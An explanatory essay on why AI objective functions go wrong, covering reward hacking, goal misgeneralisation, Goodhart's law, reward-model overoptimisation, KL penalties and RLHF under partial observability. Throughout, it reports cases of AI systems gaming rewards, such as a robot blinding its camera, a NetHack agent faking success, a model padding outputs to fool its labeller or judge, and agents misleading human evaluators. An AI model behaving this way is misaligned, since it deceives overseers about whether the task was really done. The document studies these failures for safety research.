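# Why objective functions for AI systems go wrong: partial observability, feedback loops and embedding in the environment

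## What a wrong objective function is, and why its causes might be general

An objective function is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour, or the results of that behaviour, into a number. Training adjusts the system to increase that number. Designers usually want a high score only because they expect a system that achieves one to also do its job. An objective function is wrong when that expectation fails. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls a formal objective wrong if maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training cannot fix this problem, since it only makes the system better at maximising the wrong objective.

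"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, aimed to shift the discussion of AI accidents from superintelligent machines to faults that engineers could study in ordinary systems. It also claimed that wrong objectives share a handful of causes, even though they look different from case to case.

### The cleaning robot and its reward

Their running example is a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office with common tools. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the robot is the agent and the office is its environment. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$: where the desks stand, where the dirt lies, where the robot is. The robot receives some representation of that state and takes an action $a_t$, such as driving forward or wiping a desk. One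 step later it gets a reward $r_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Its policy is the rule that picks actions from what it has observed so far, and learning means changing the policy. The quantity to maximise is the expected return. In the simplest case, as in the course slides of Rose-Hulman (2020), the return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + r_{t+3} + \dots$$

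Because rewards are summed over time, exploiting a small flaw that gives reward at every step can earn more than completing the intended task, which is rewarded once. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can keep collecting reward for as long as it runs by making messes and cleaning them up.

This scheme leaves out the intended objective, which is what the people in the office want. Here that is a clean office, whether or not anyone has written it down. The implemented reward function is the program, sensor, model or person that turns information about the office into a number. In this case it might be a routine that counts messes in the camera image. The observed reward is the number that reaches the robot.

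Errors can enter between any two of these. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give an example of each kind. An agent playing a boat-racing game went round and round a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The scoring program worked as written, but points were a poor stand-in for winning. Their second example is hypothetical: a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. There the program may be faultless and the number still wrong. Everitt and colleagues cover both with one formula,

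$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

in which $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, $\hat{R}(s)$ is the observed reward, and $C_s$ is a "corruption function" that may differ from state to state. Folding everything into $C$ is convenient for proofs, though it hides which part of the system needs mending. It does make clear why the problem is worse than noise. Random errors average out over many trials, whereas a shower that pays full reward every time looks more attractive with every visit.

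A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the intended objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. By this test, a proxy can score every outcome ten points too high without being misspecified, but it is misspecified if it ranks a hidden mess above a half-cleaned room.

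Reward hacking is gaining observed reward in a way that does not serve the intended objective. The standard example is a robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, also applies the term to exploiting a learned reward model, passing only the visible test cases, manipulating the software in which a task runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, even though such neglect involves no trick.

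### A right objective, wrongly learned

A system can also go wrong when its reward function is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was moved to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end, because they had learned to go right. The reward function contained no error to correct, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. Changing the training data helped, and agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in only 2% of the training levels.

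*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the skills carry over to the new situation but the goal does not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planning system a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralisation worse, since the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

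Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, which blurs a useful distinction between a wrong objective and faulty learning. The score that the implemented reward function gives to the bad behaviour separates the two. The boat circling in its lagoon scores high, so the objective is wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so the learning is at fault. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one could call the choice of training levels part of the specification, but the two faults need different repairs. Amodei and colleagues had already put them in separate classes, one of which covers a correct objective with poor training data.

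### Six sources and one claim

For reward hacking they named six sources:

- Partially observed goals: the robot sees the office only in part and imperfectly, so designers reward what it sees, and what it sees can improve while the office does not.
- Complicated systems: the chance that some usable fault affects the reward function grows with the complexity of the agent and of its available strategies, much as bugs multiply in longer programs.
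- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to a concept may need a learned model to recognise the concept, and such models give badly wrong answers on some inputs.
- Goodhart's law: a quantity that tracks success under ordinary conditions, such as the amount of bleach the robot uses, stops tracking it once the robot maximises it and pours bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: an objective can contain a part that reinforces itself, as when a system shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular still.
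- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach can tamper with the device.

These six items differ in kind. Complexity makes every other fault more likely. Goodhart's law describes what optimisation does to a gap between proxy and goal, whatever caused the gap, and the authors treat feedback loops as a special case of it. Partial observation, feedback and embedding are closer to causes in the ordinary sense, because each is a feature of the situation and produces the gap.

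Amodei and colleagues write that their examples suggest "a more fruitful perspective", namely that wrong objectives come from general causes that make the right one hard to choose. If so, weakening one cause would help many designers at once. They are answering the objection that a bad objective shows only that a particular designer did poor work, in which case the remedy would be to choose better next time and researchers would have nothing to study. They make a similar argument about side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad for a painting robot and a cleaning robot alike, so a solution found for one might transfer to the other.

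This modest argument rests on a list of examples, several of them invented, and it recommends a way of looking at the problem more than it proves a fact. The paper also acknowledges that careful engineering might prevent some hacks, such as those that exploit a memory bug in the reward program, and that designers of the simple systems of 2016 could often catch a bad objective in testing and replace it.

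In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found near-universal flaws. Incompetence is a poor explanation for this, because it would have to apply to nearly everyone who published in the field. But the checks are simple, so more careful designers could have avoided the flaws that the checks exposed.

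### What "structural" means, and where each cause acts

A cause is structural if it lies in the set-up (what the sensors can detect, where the data come from, what computes the reward) and therefore recurs when the designer or the task changes. Structural causes make errors likely and hard to spot, but the designer's skill still matters and not every objective will be wrong. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of optimising under an information bottleneck, where the bottleneck is the compression of many human criteria into one score. This is a stronger claim than the 2016 paper's.

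The three main causes act at different points on one loop. The state of the office produces a measurement, the measurement becomes a reward, the reward changes the robot's policy, and the robot's actions change the office.

Partial observability limits what the measurement includes. Dirt behind a cabinet doesn't lower the robot's reward if no camera covers the spot. The reward can therefore be wrong even when the measurement is accurate about everything it includes.

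Feedback changes what a measurement means, even if the measurement stays accurate. The advertising system may count every click correctly. Clicks were meant to show which advertisements people find useful, but after some weeks they also depend on which ones the system has been printing in large type.

An agent embedded in its environment can affect the process that measures its performance. The camera, the wiring and the computer that keeps the score are in the same office as the robot, which can reach them with its arm or its software.

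A single behaviour can have two of these causes. The robot that closes its eyes gains reward by doing so because the reward depends on what it sees and because it controls its own camera. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. If the camera were locked open, it would still miss some corners, and if cameras covered every corner, the robot could still unplug them.

### Cases from a game, a reactor and a code generator

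Examples have accumulated since 2016. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent scores well through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designer did not want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is under-constrained, and the agent gets round the task by exploiting a glitch or an omission.

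The division between flawed rewards and flawed environments depends more on how a problem was fixed than on what caused it, as a case from the strategy game StarCraft II shows. Agents in training learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over their units and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flawed environment. If the researchers had added a penalty instead, it would have counted as a flawed reward. A feedback loop doesn't fit easily into either category, because the reward can be sound and the environment free of bugs at first, and the fault builds up through use.

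In 2024 researchers trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters on the screen keep changing their appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function, which checked for the Oracle's symbol, recorded a success. The reward function was based on a partial observation of the game, a symbol that had indicated the character reliably enough until an agent found this exception. Earlier algorithms had worked in the same environment without finding it, but that didn't prove the reward was safe.

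The second case comes from fusion research. A team trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again, and the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. In this case the controller did achieve its stated goal. The 2016 paper would class the strain as a negative side effect, because the objective covered one aspect of a large environment and gave no weight to the rest. This case fits the incompetence view best, since the physicists knew about the strain and nobody had put it into the reward, although the knowledge was so obvious to them that no human operator had ever needed to be told.

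In the third case, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to build an archive covering every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the second model copied those skills into its labels, so the archive looked more varied than it was. The evaluator was relying on text written by the system it was evaluating, which is a mild form of embedding. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

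The 26 accounts in the collection cannot show how common these failures are, because people submit surprising stories and nobody counts the reward functions that worked. But similar failures recur across separate projects with different designers. For example, a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning and a six-legged robot whose gaits came from an evolutionary algorithm both found ways to move with almost no use of their feet.

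One of the survey's successes is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its objective was simply to win. In Go, the whole board is visible, the rules define winning the same way however the program plays, and its moves cannot interfere with the scoring. Partial observation, feedback and embedding therefore had almost no way to make the objective go wrong. DeepMind also ran the tokamak project, with physicists in Lausanne, and there the objective left out something that mattered. The difference between the two tasks explains this better than a difference in competence does.

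## How optimisation turns a small error in the objective into a large one

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has tracked the intended objective in the cases they have seen. For example, a chatbot's longer answers are often more informative. But optimisation selects the options with the highest proxy scores. Those options are rare, so the designers have seen few or none of them, and the correlation in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well they meet the intended objective.

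In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law now covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Garrabrant had first proposed the four forms in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball.

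Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy, which is present in any proxy that is not identical to the goal. Height helps a basketball player, but so do many other things, so a coach who picks a team by height alone gets tall players of mixed ability. According to the post, the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.

In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores lie in a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but that pattern did not extend to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

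Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a short person who practises basketball to get taller will not grow. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which the optimiser's own actions break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A developer uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to place windmills, but once there are enough windmills, they change the wind.

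Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. If scouts select players by height, aspiring professionals have a reason to lie about their height.

The windmills are a small feedback loop. Another causal example, a teacher who simply changes the grades, resembles an agent embedded in the same environment as its scorer. Partial observability acts mostly through the regressional and extremal forms, because whatever the proxy leaves out is noise in ordinary cases and can dominate in extreme ones.

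### Normally distributed error

Suppose that each option has a goal value $V$ and that the proxy $U$ measures it with an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between $U$ and $V$ is then about 0.71.

Now take an option with proxy score $u$. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each must on average account for half of the score:

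$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. If we choose the option with the highest proxy score $U$ out of 1,000, its score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.6, because $U$ has variance 2. On average, half of that score, about 2.3, is goal value $V$, and the other half is error. Selecting directly on $V$ would have given an average goal value of about 3.24.

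With a million options, the winning proxy score rises to about 6.9 and the goal value to about 3.4. The gap between them is larger than before, but the goal value has still improved. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, stronger selection would always be worthwhile.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayes's rule gives the right discount. Here the discount halves every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking of options unchanged. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that this form belongs under Goodhart's law at all, since an imperfect correlation always leaves some error and the law's name suggests an unexpected failure. The objection has some force, because the more worrying failures are those in which further optimisation makes the result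 worse, and independent normal noise cannot produce them.

Selecting harder on a proxy can undo the gains in the goal. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the proxy $U$ and the goal $V$ are normally distributed and correlated, but only points within a distance $n$ of the average are allowed, so $U^2 + V^2 \le n^2$. In a modest sample, the point with the highest $U$ tends to have a high $V$ as well. In a large enough sample, that point lies close to $U = n$, $V = 0$, so its goal value is back near the average, even though $U$ and $V$ are as strongly correlated as ever across ordinary points.

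### Heavy-tailed error

Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much less so in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns, where the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a proxy is heavy-tailed and the goal value is not, selecting strongly for a high proxy score can produce no gain in the goal value.

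An option with a proxy score of 10 might have $V = 5$ and $X = 5$, or $V = 0$ and $X = 10$. If both quantities are standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If $X$ instead has a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, the uneven split is about 20,000 times as likely as the even one. The expected goal value at a score of 10 then drops from 5 to about 0.4. At a score of 100, it is about 0.04, compared with 50 under normal error.

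The correlation between $U$ and $V$ in this example is 0.5. If the error were a hundredth as large, the correlation would be above 0.999, but the failure would still occur, though at higher scores.

The theorem has four conditions:

- $X$ and $V$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
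- The tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $X$: for some $p > 1$, the ratio $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V],$$

so the options that pass an extremely high threshold are on average no better than options picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. In that range a higher score is bad news.

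Kwa and colleagues show that if the error's tail falls off fast enough and $V$ has no upper limit, selection on $U$ instead raises $V$ without bound. But this result also requires the error to be independent of $V$. They describe an error that is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It has a light tail and averages zero at every value of $V$. Yet the options with the highest $U$ almost all fall in this mediocre range of $V$, because a large error there is more common than a large $V$. However high the threshold on $U$, the typical option that passes it has a $V$ of at most 1.

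### Learned reward models as proxies

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score.

The comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible answers. For the rest, the reward model has to extrapolate from features that correlated with preferred answers in its training data. In a case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Combining several reward models is of limited help because, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes, they make correlated errors when they share their initial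 training.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, with similar results. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained each of four models on four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs went wrong. In that run, a small model answered factual questions and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. On questions held out from training, the judge eventually marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headers, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". To test whether format alone was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content, and their scores mostly rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The judge was therefore biased towards this format for every model, though only one run exploited the bias. After Su replaced the long grading prompt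 with a five-line one, the problem did not recur.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. They used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequences they found were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would have changed the policy greatly while raising the reward very little. These results suggest that the error is light-tailed, although a search of this size could miss rare extreme values. If light-tailed error is also independent of quality, strong optimisation should never make answers worse. Earlier experiments had shown that it does, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and quality are not independent.

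### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard experiment on this question comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring how far a proxy departs from human judgement would have required a very large number of human ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

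They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

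With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both curves $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

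The loss term $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner. They attribute the early gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual decline in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on.

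The experiment used a model in place of humans, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected no adversarial Goodhart from their GPT-3-generation systems, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

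The most direct update, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026), used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, it reports the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. This growth is very slow, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In the paper's mathematical model, the KL divergence that a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of its size. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and trained no policy, and again no humans supplied the labels.

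Their proof uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops helping but never hurts. With ordinary reward models, harder optimisation can reduce the gold reward, because these models give confident scores to answers about which the data contain almost no information.

One remedy is to collect fresh feedback during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites 2025 experiments in which repeated rounds did reduce overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. Using an evaluator that reasons better is a less certain remedy. Wang and colleagues studied reward models that reason in text before scoring and concluded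 that better reasoning does not necessarily make them harder to exploit.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The usual safeguard in RLHF is a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$E_\pi[U] - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

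Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy also limits how much it can improve the true reward. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can improve the true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy within two nats can therefore gain at most two standard deviations, however good the proxy is.

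With heavy-tailed error, the limit on harm disappears. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that behaves like the reference except that, with probability $c/t$, it produces outcomes with reward above a huge level $t$. These outcomes add at least about $c$ to the average reward. They add roughly $(c/t)\log(1/q)$ to the KL divergence, where $q$ is their probability under the reference policy. If the tail is heavy, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. A policy can thus have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they think that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy.

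Experiments with KL penalties have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer legal questions lost accuracy at a very small divergence. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, with the KL divergence still below 0.01. Training software often averages KL divergence over tokens, and if it did so here, the divergence over whole answers was larger than this figure. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations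 and legal jargon.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They call a reward function a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's level. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal human driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but prevented drivers on the ramps from reaching their destinations.

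Their theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the change in true reward. Write $\Delta R$ and $\Delta \tilde{R}$ for the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the reference policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\Delta R \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta \tilde{R} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds about $0.44\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem covers only policies whose situations and actions also sometimes occur under the reference policy.

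This penalty differs from the usual one in two respects. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in a given situation, and small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually brought patients to very different glucose levels. Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare outcomes far more heavily than KL does. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as probable, it counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. Kwa and colleagues' construction therefore fails under a chi-squared penalty when the error follows the t-distribution used above, because the penalty grows in proportion to $t$ instead of vanishing.

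Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
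| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes (toy task) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse, but the resulting policies improved less than those trained on the true reward. In traffic and glucose control, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%, presumably because the best policies there are far from the reference. The KL penalty on actions produced almost no improvement in the pandemic task and made glucose control slightly worse.

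These results also depend on choosing the right penalty strength, which the researchers did by looking at the true reward. A designer who could routinely do that would have little need for a proxy. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but it depends on $r$, which a designer can estimate only from cases where someone has judged the true outcome. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

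## Goals that the agent or its evaluator can observe only in part

Designers must see the true outcome at least some of the time to choose a good penalty strength. In many tasks they cannot, because the sensors and people that supply the reward observe only part of the world.

A cleaning robot works for ten steps in an office with five messes and can clean at most one mess per step. After each step, the reward program subtracts one point for every mess in the camera image. A robot that cleans one mess per step sees four messes after the first step, then three, two, one and none, so it scores −10 in total. A robot that covers its camera sees no messes and scores 0. If the program instead counted the messes in the office, cleaning would still score −10, but covering the camera would score −50, because all five messes would remain after every step.

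A score of 0 does not look suspicious, since a robot in a spotless office would earn it too. For the same reason, capping the reward does not help. Amodei and colleagues note that caps can guard against rare strategies with very high payoffs but cannot stop a robot from closing its eyes. The robot could also get this score without interfering with its camera, by throwing an opaque sheet over the messes.

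### Rewarding a belief instead of an image

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, each a complete description of the office, including whether the robot's eyes are open;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
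- a true reward $R(s)$ for each state, here minus the number of messes in the office;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid s)$, the chance that the robot receives observation $o$ in state $s$.

The robot never receives the state itself. It can, however, compute a belief state $b$, which assigns to every state the probability that the office is now in that state, given all past observations and actions. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

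$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. A designer can now reward the robot for its belief instead of its camera image, using the average true reward over the states that remain possible:

$$\rho(b) = \sum_s b(s) R(s).$$

If the probabilities in $b$ are correct, then averaging $\rho(b_t)$ over all the histories that a policy can produce gives the same number as averaging $R(s_t)$. This holds at every step, and therefore for the total:

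$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t \rho(b_t)\right] = E_\pi\left[\sum_t R(s_t)\right].$$

Every policy has the same expected score under both rewards. Because the belief depends only on past observations and actions, $\rho$ is a reward function over observations and actions that is equivalent to the true objective. Amodei and colleagues refer to this construction when they note that such a function always exists.

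Scoring the robot on its beliefs about the office removes its reason to close its eyes. If it knows about five messes and then shuts its eyes, it still believes there are five messes and scores −50. Covering the messes with a sheet doesn't change its score either. As long as its beliefs are correct, the robot can raise its score, on average, only by improving the office.

The belief has to be correct, though, which requires a correct model of the world. Suppose the transition probabilities wrongly include a colleague who clears each remaining mess with probability one half at every step. If the agent closes its eyes, the expected number of messes falls from 5 to 2.5, then to 1.25 and so on, and the score over ten steps is about −5. If it keeps its eyes open and cleans, the camera keeps correcting the belief, and the score is −10. Closing its eyes is again the better policy, as it is for any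 assumed clearing rate above about one third.

The construction is also too large for most real tasks. If each of 50 places may contain a mess, there are $2^{50}$ possible layouts, or about $10^{15}$, and the belief needs a probability for each. The reward at one step may also depend on something the camera recorded hundreds of steps earlier. Amodei and colleagues call such reward functions "prohibitively hard to use in practice" because of these long-term dependencies. A designer can simplify, for instance by treating the places as independent, but every simplification adds an error to the model, and training favours policies that exploit such errors.

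Finally, the formula for $\rho$ contains $R(s)$, so the designer must already be able to score any state correctly. That may be feasible for messes on a floor, but developers have to rely on human judgement to score an essay or a piece of software, as in RLHF.

### How the outcome looks to a human evaluator

Human evaluators also have blind spots. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved of a hand that was merely in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. The paper also cites a 2024 simulation by Cloud and colleagues in which the overseer could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

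*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF learns when the agent sees the complete state but the evaluator sees only part of it. This setting is meant to model products such as ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages the system has read.

Let $\vec{s}$ be a run of the system, written as a sequence of states, and $G(\vec{s})$ its true return. An evaluator who saw everything would compare two runs and prefer $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{s}\,'$ with probability

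$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better run. Each difference in return corresponds to exactly one probability. With enough comparisons, a learning algorithm can therefore work back to the returns, up to a constant that has no effect on which policy is best.

Now let the evaluator see only $O(\vec{s})$, the sequence of observations that the run produces, such as a log file. From the log the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))$ about which run took place, and judges it by its expected return. Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats the comparisons as if they were about the runs themselves. What it recovers is the return as it looks to the human:

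$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}\,').$$

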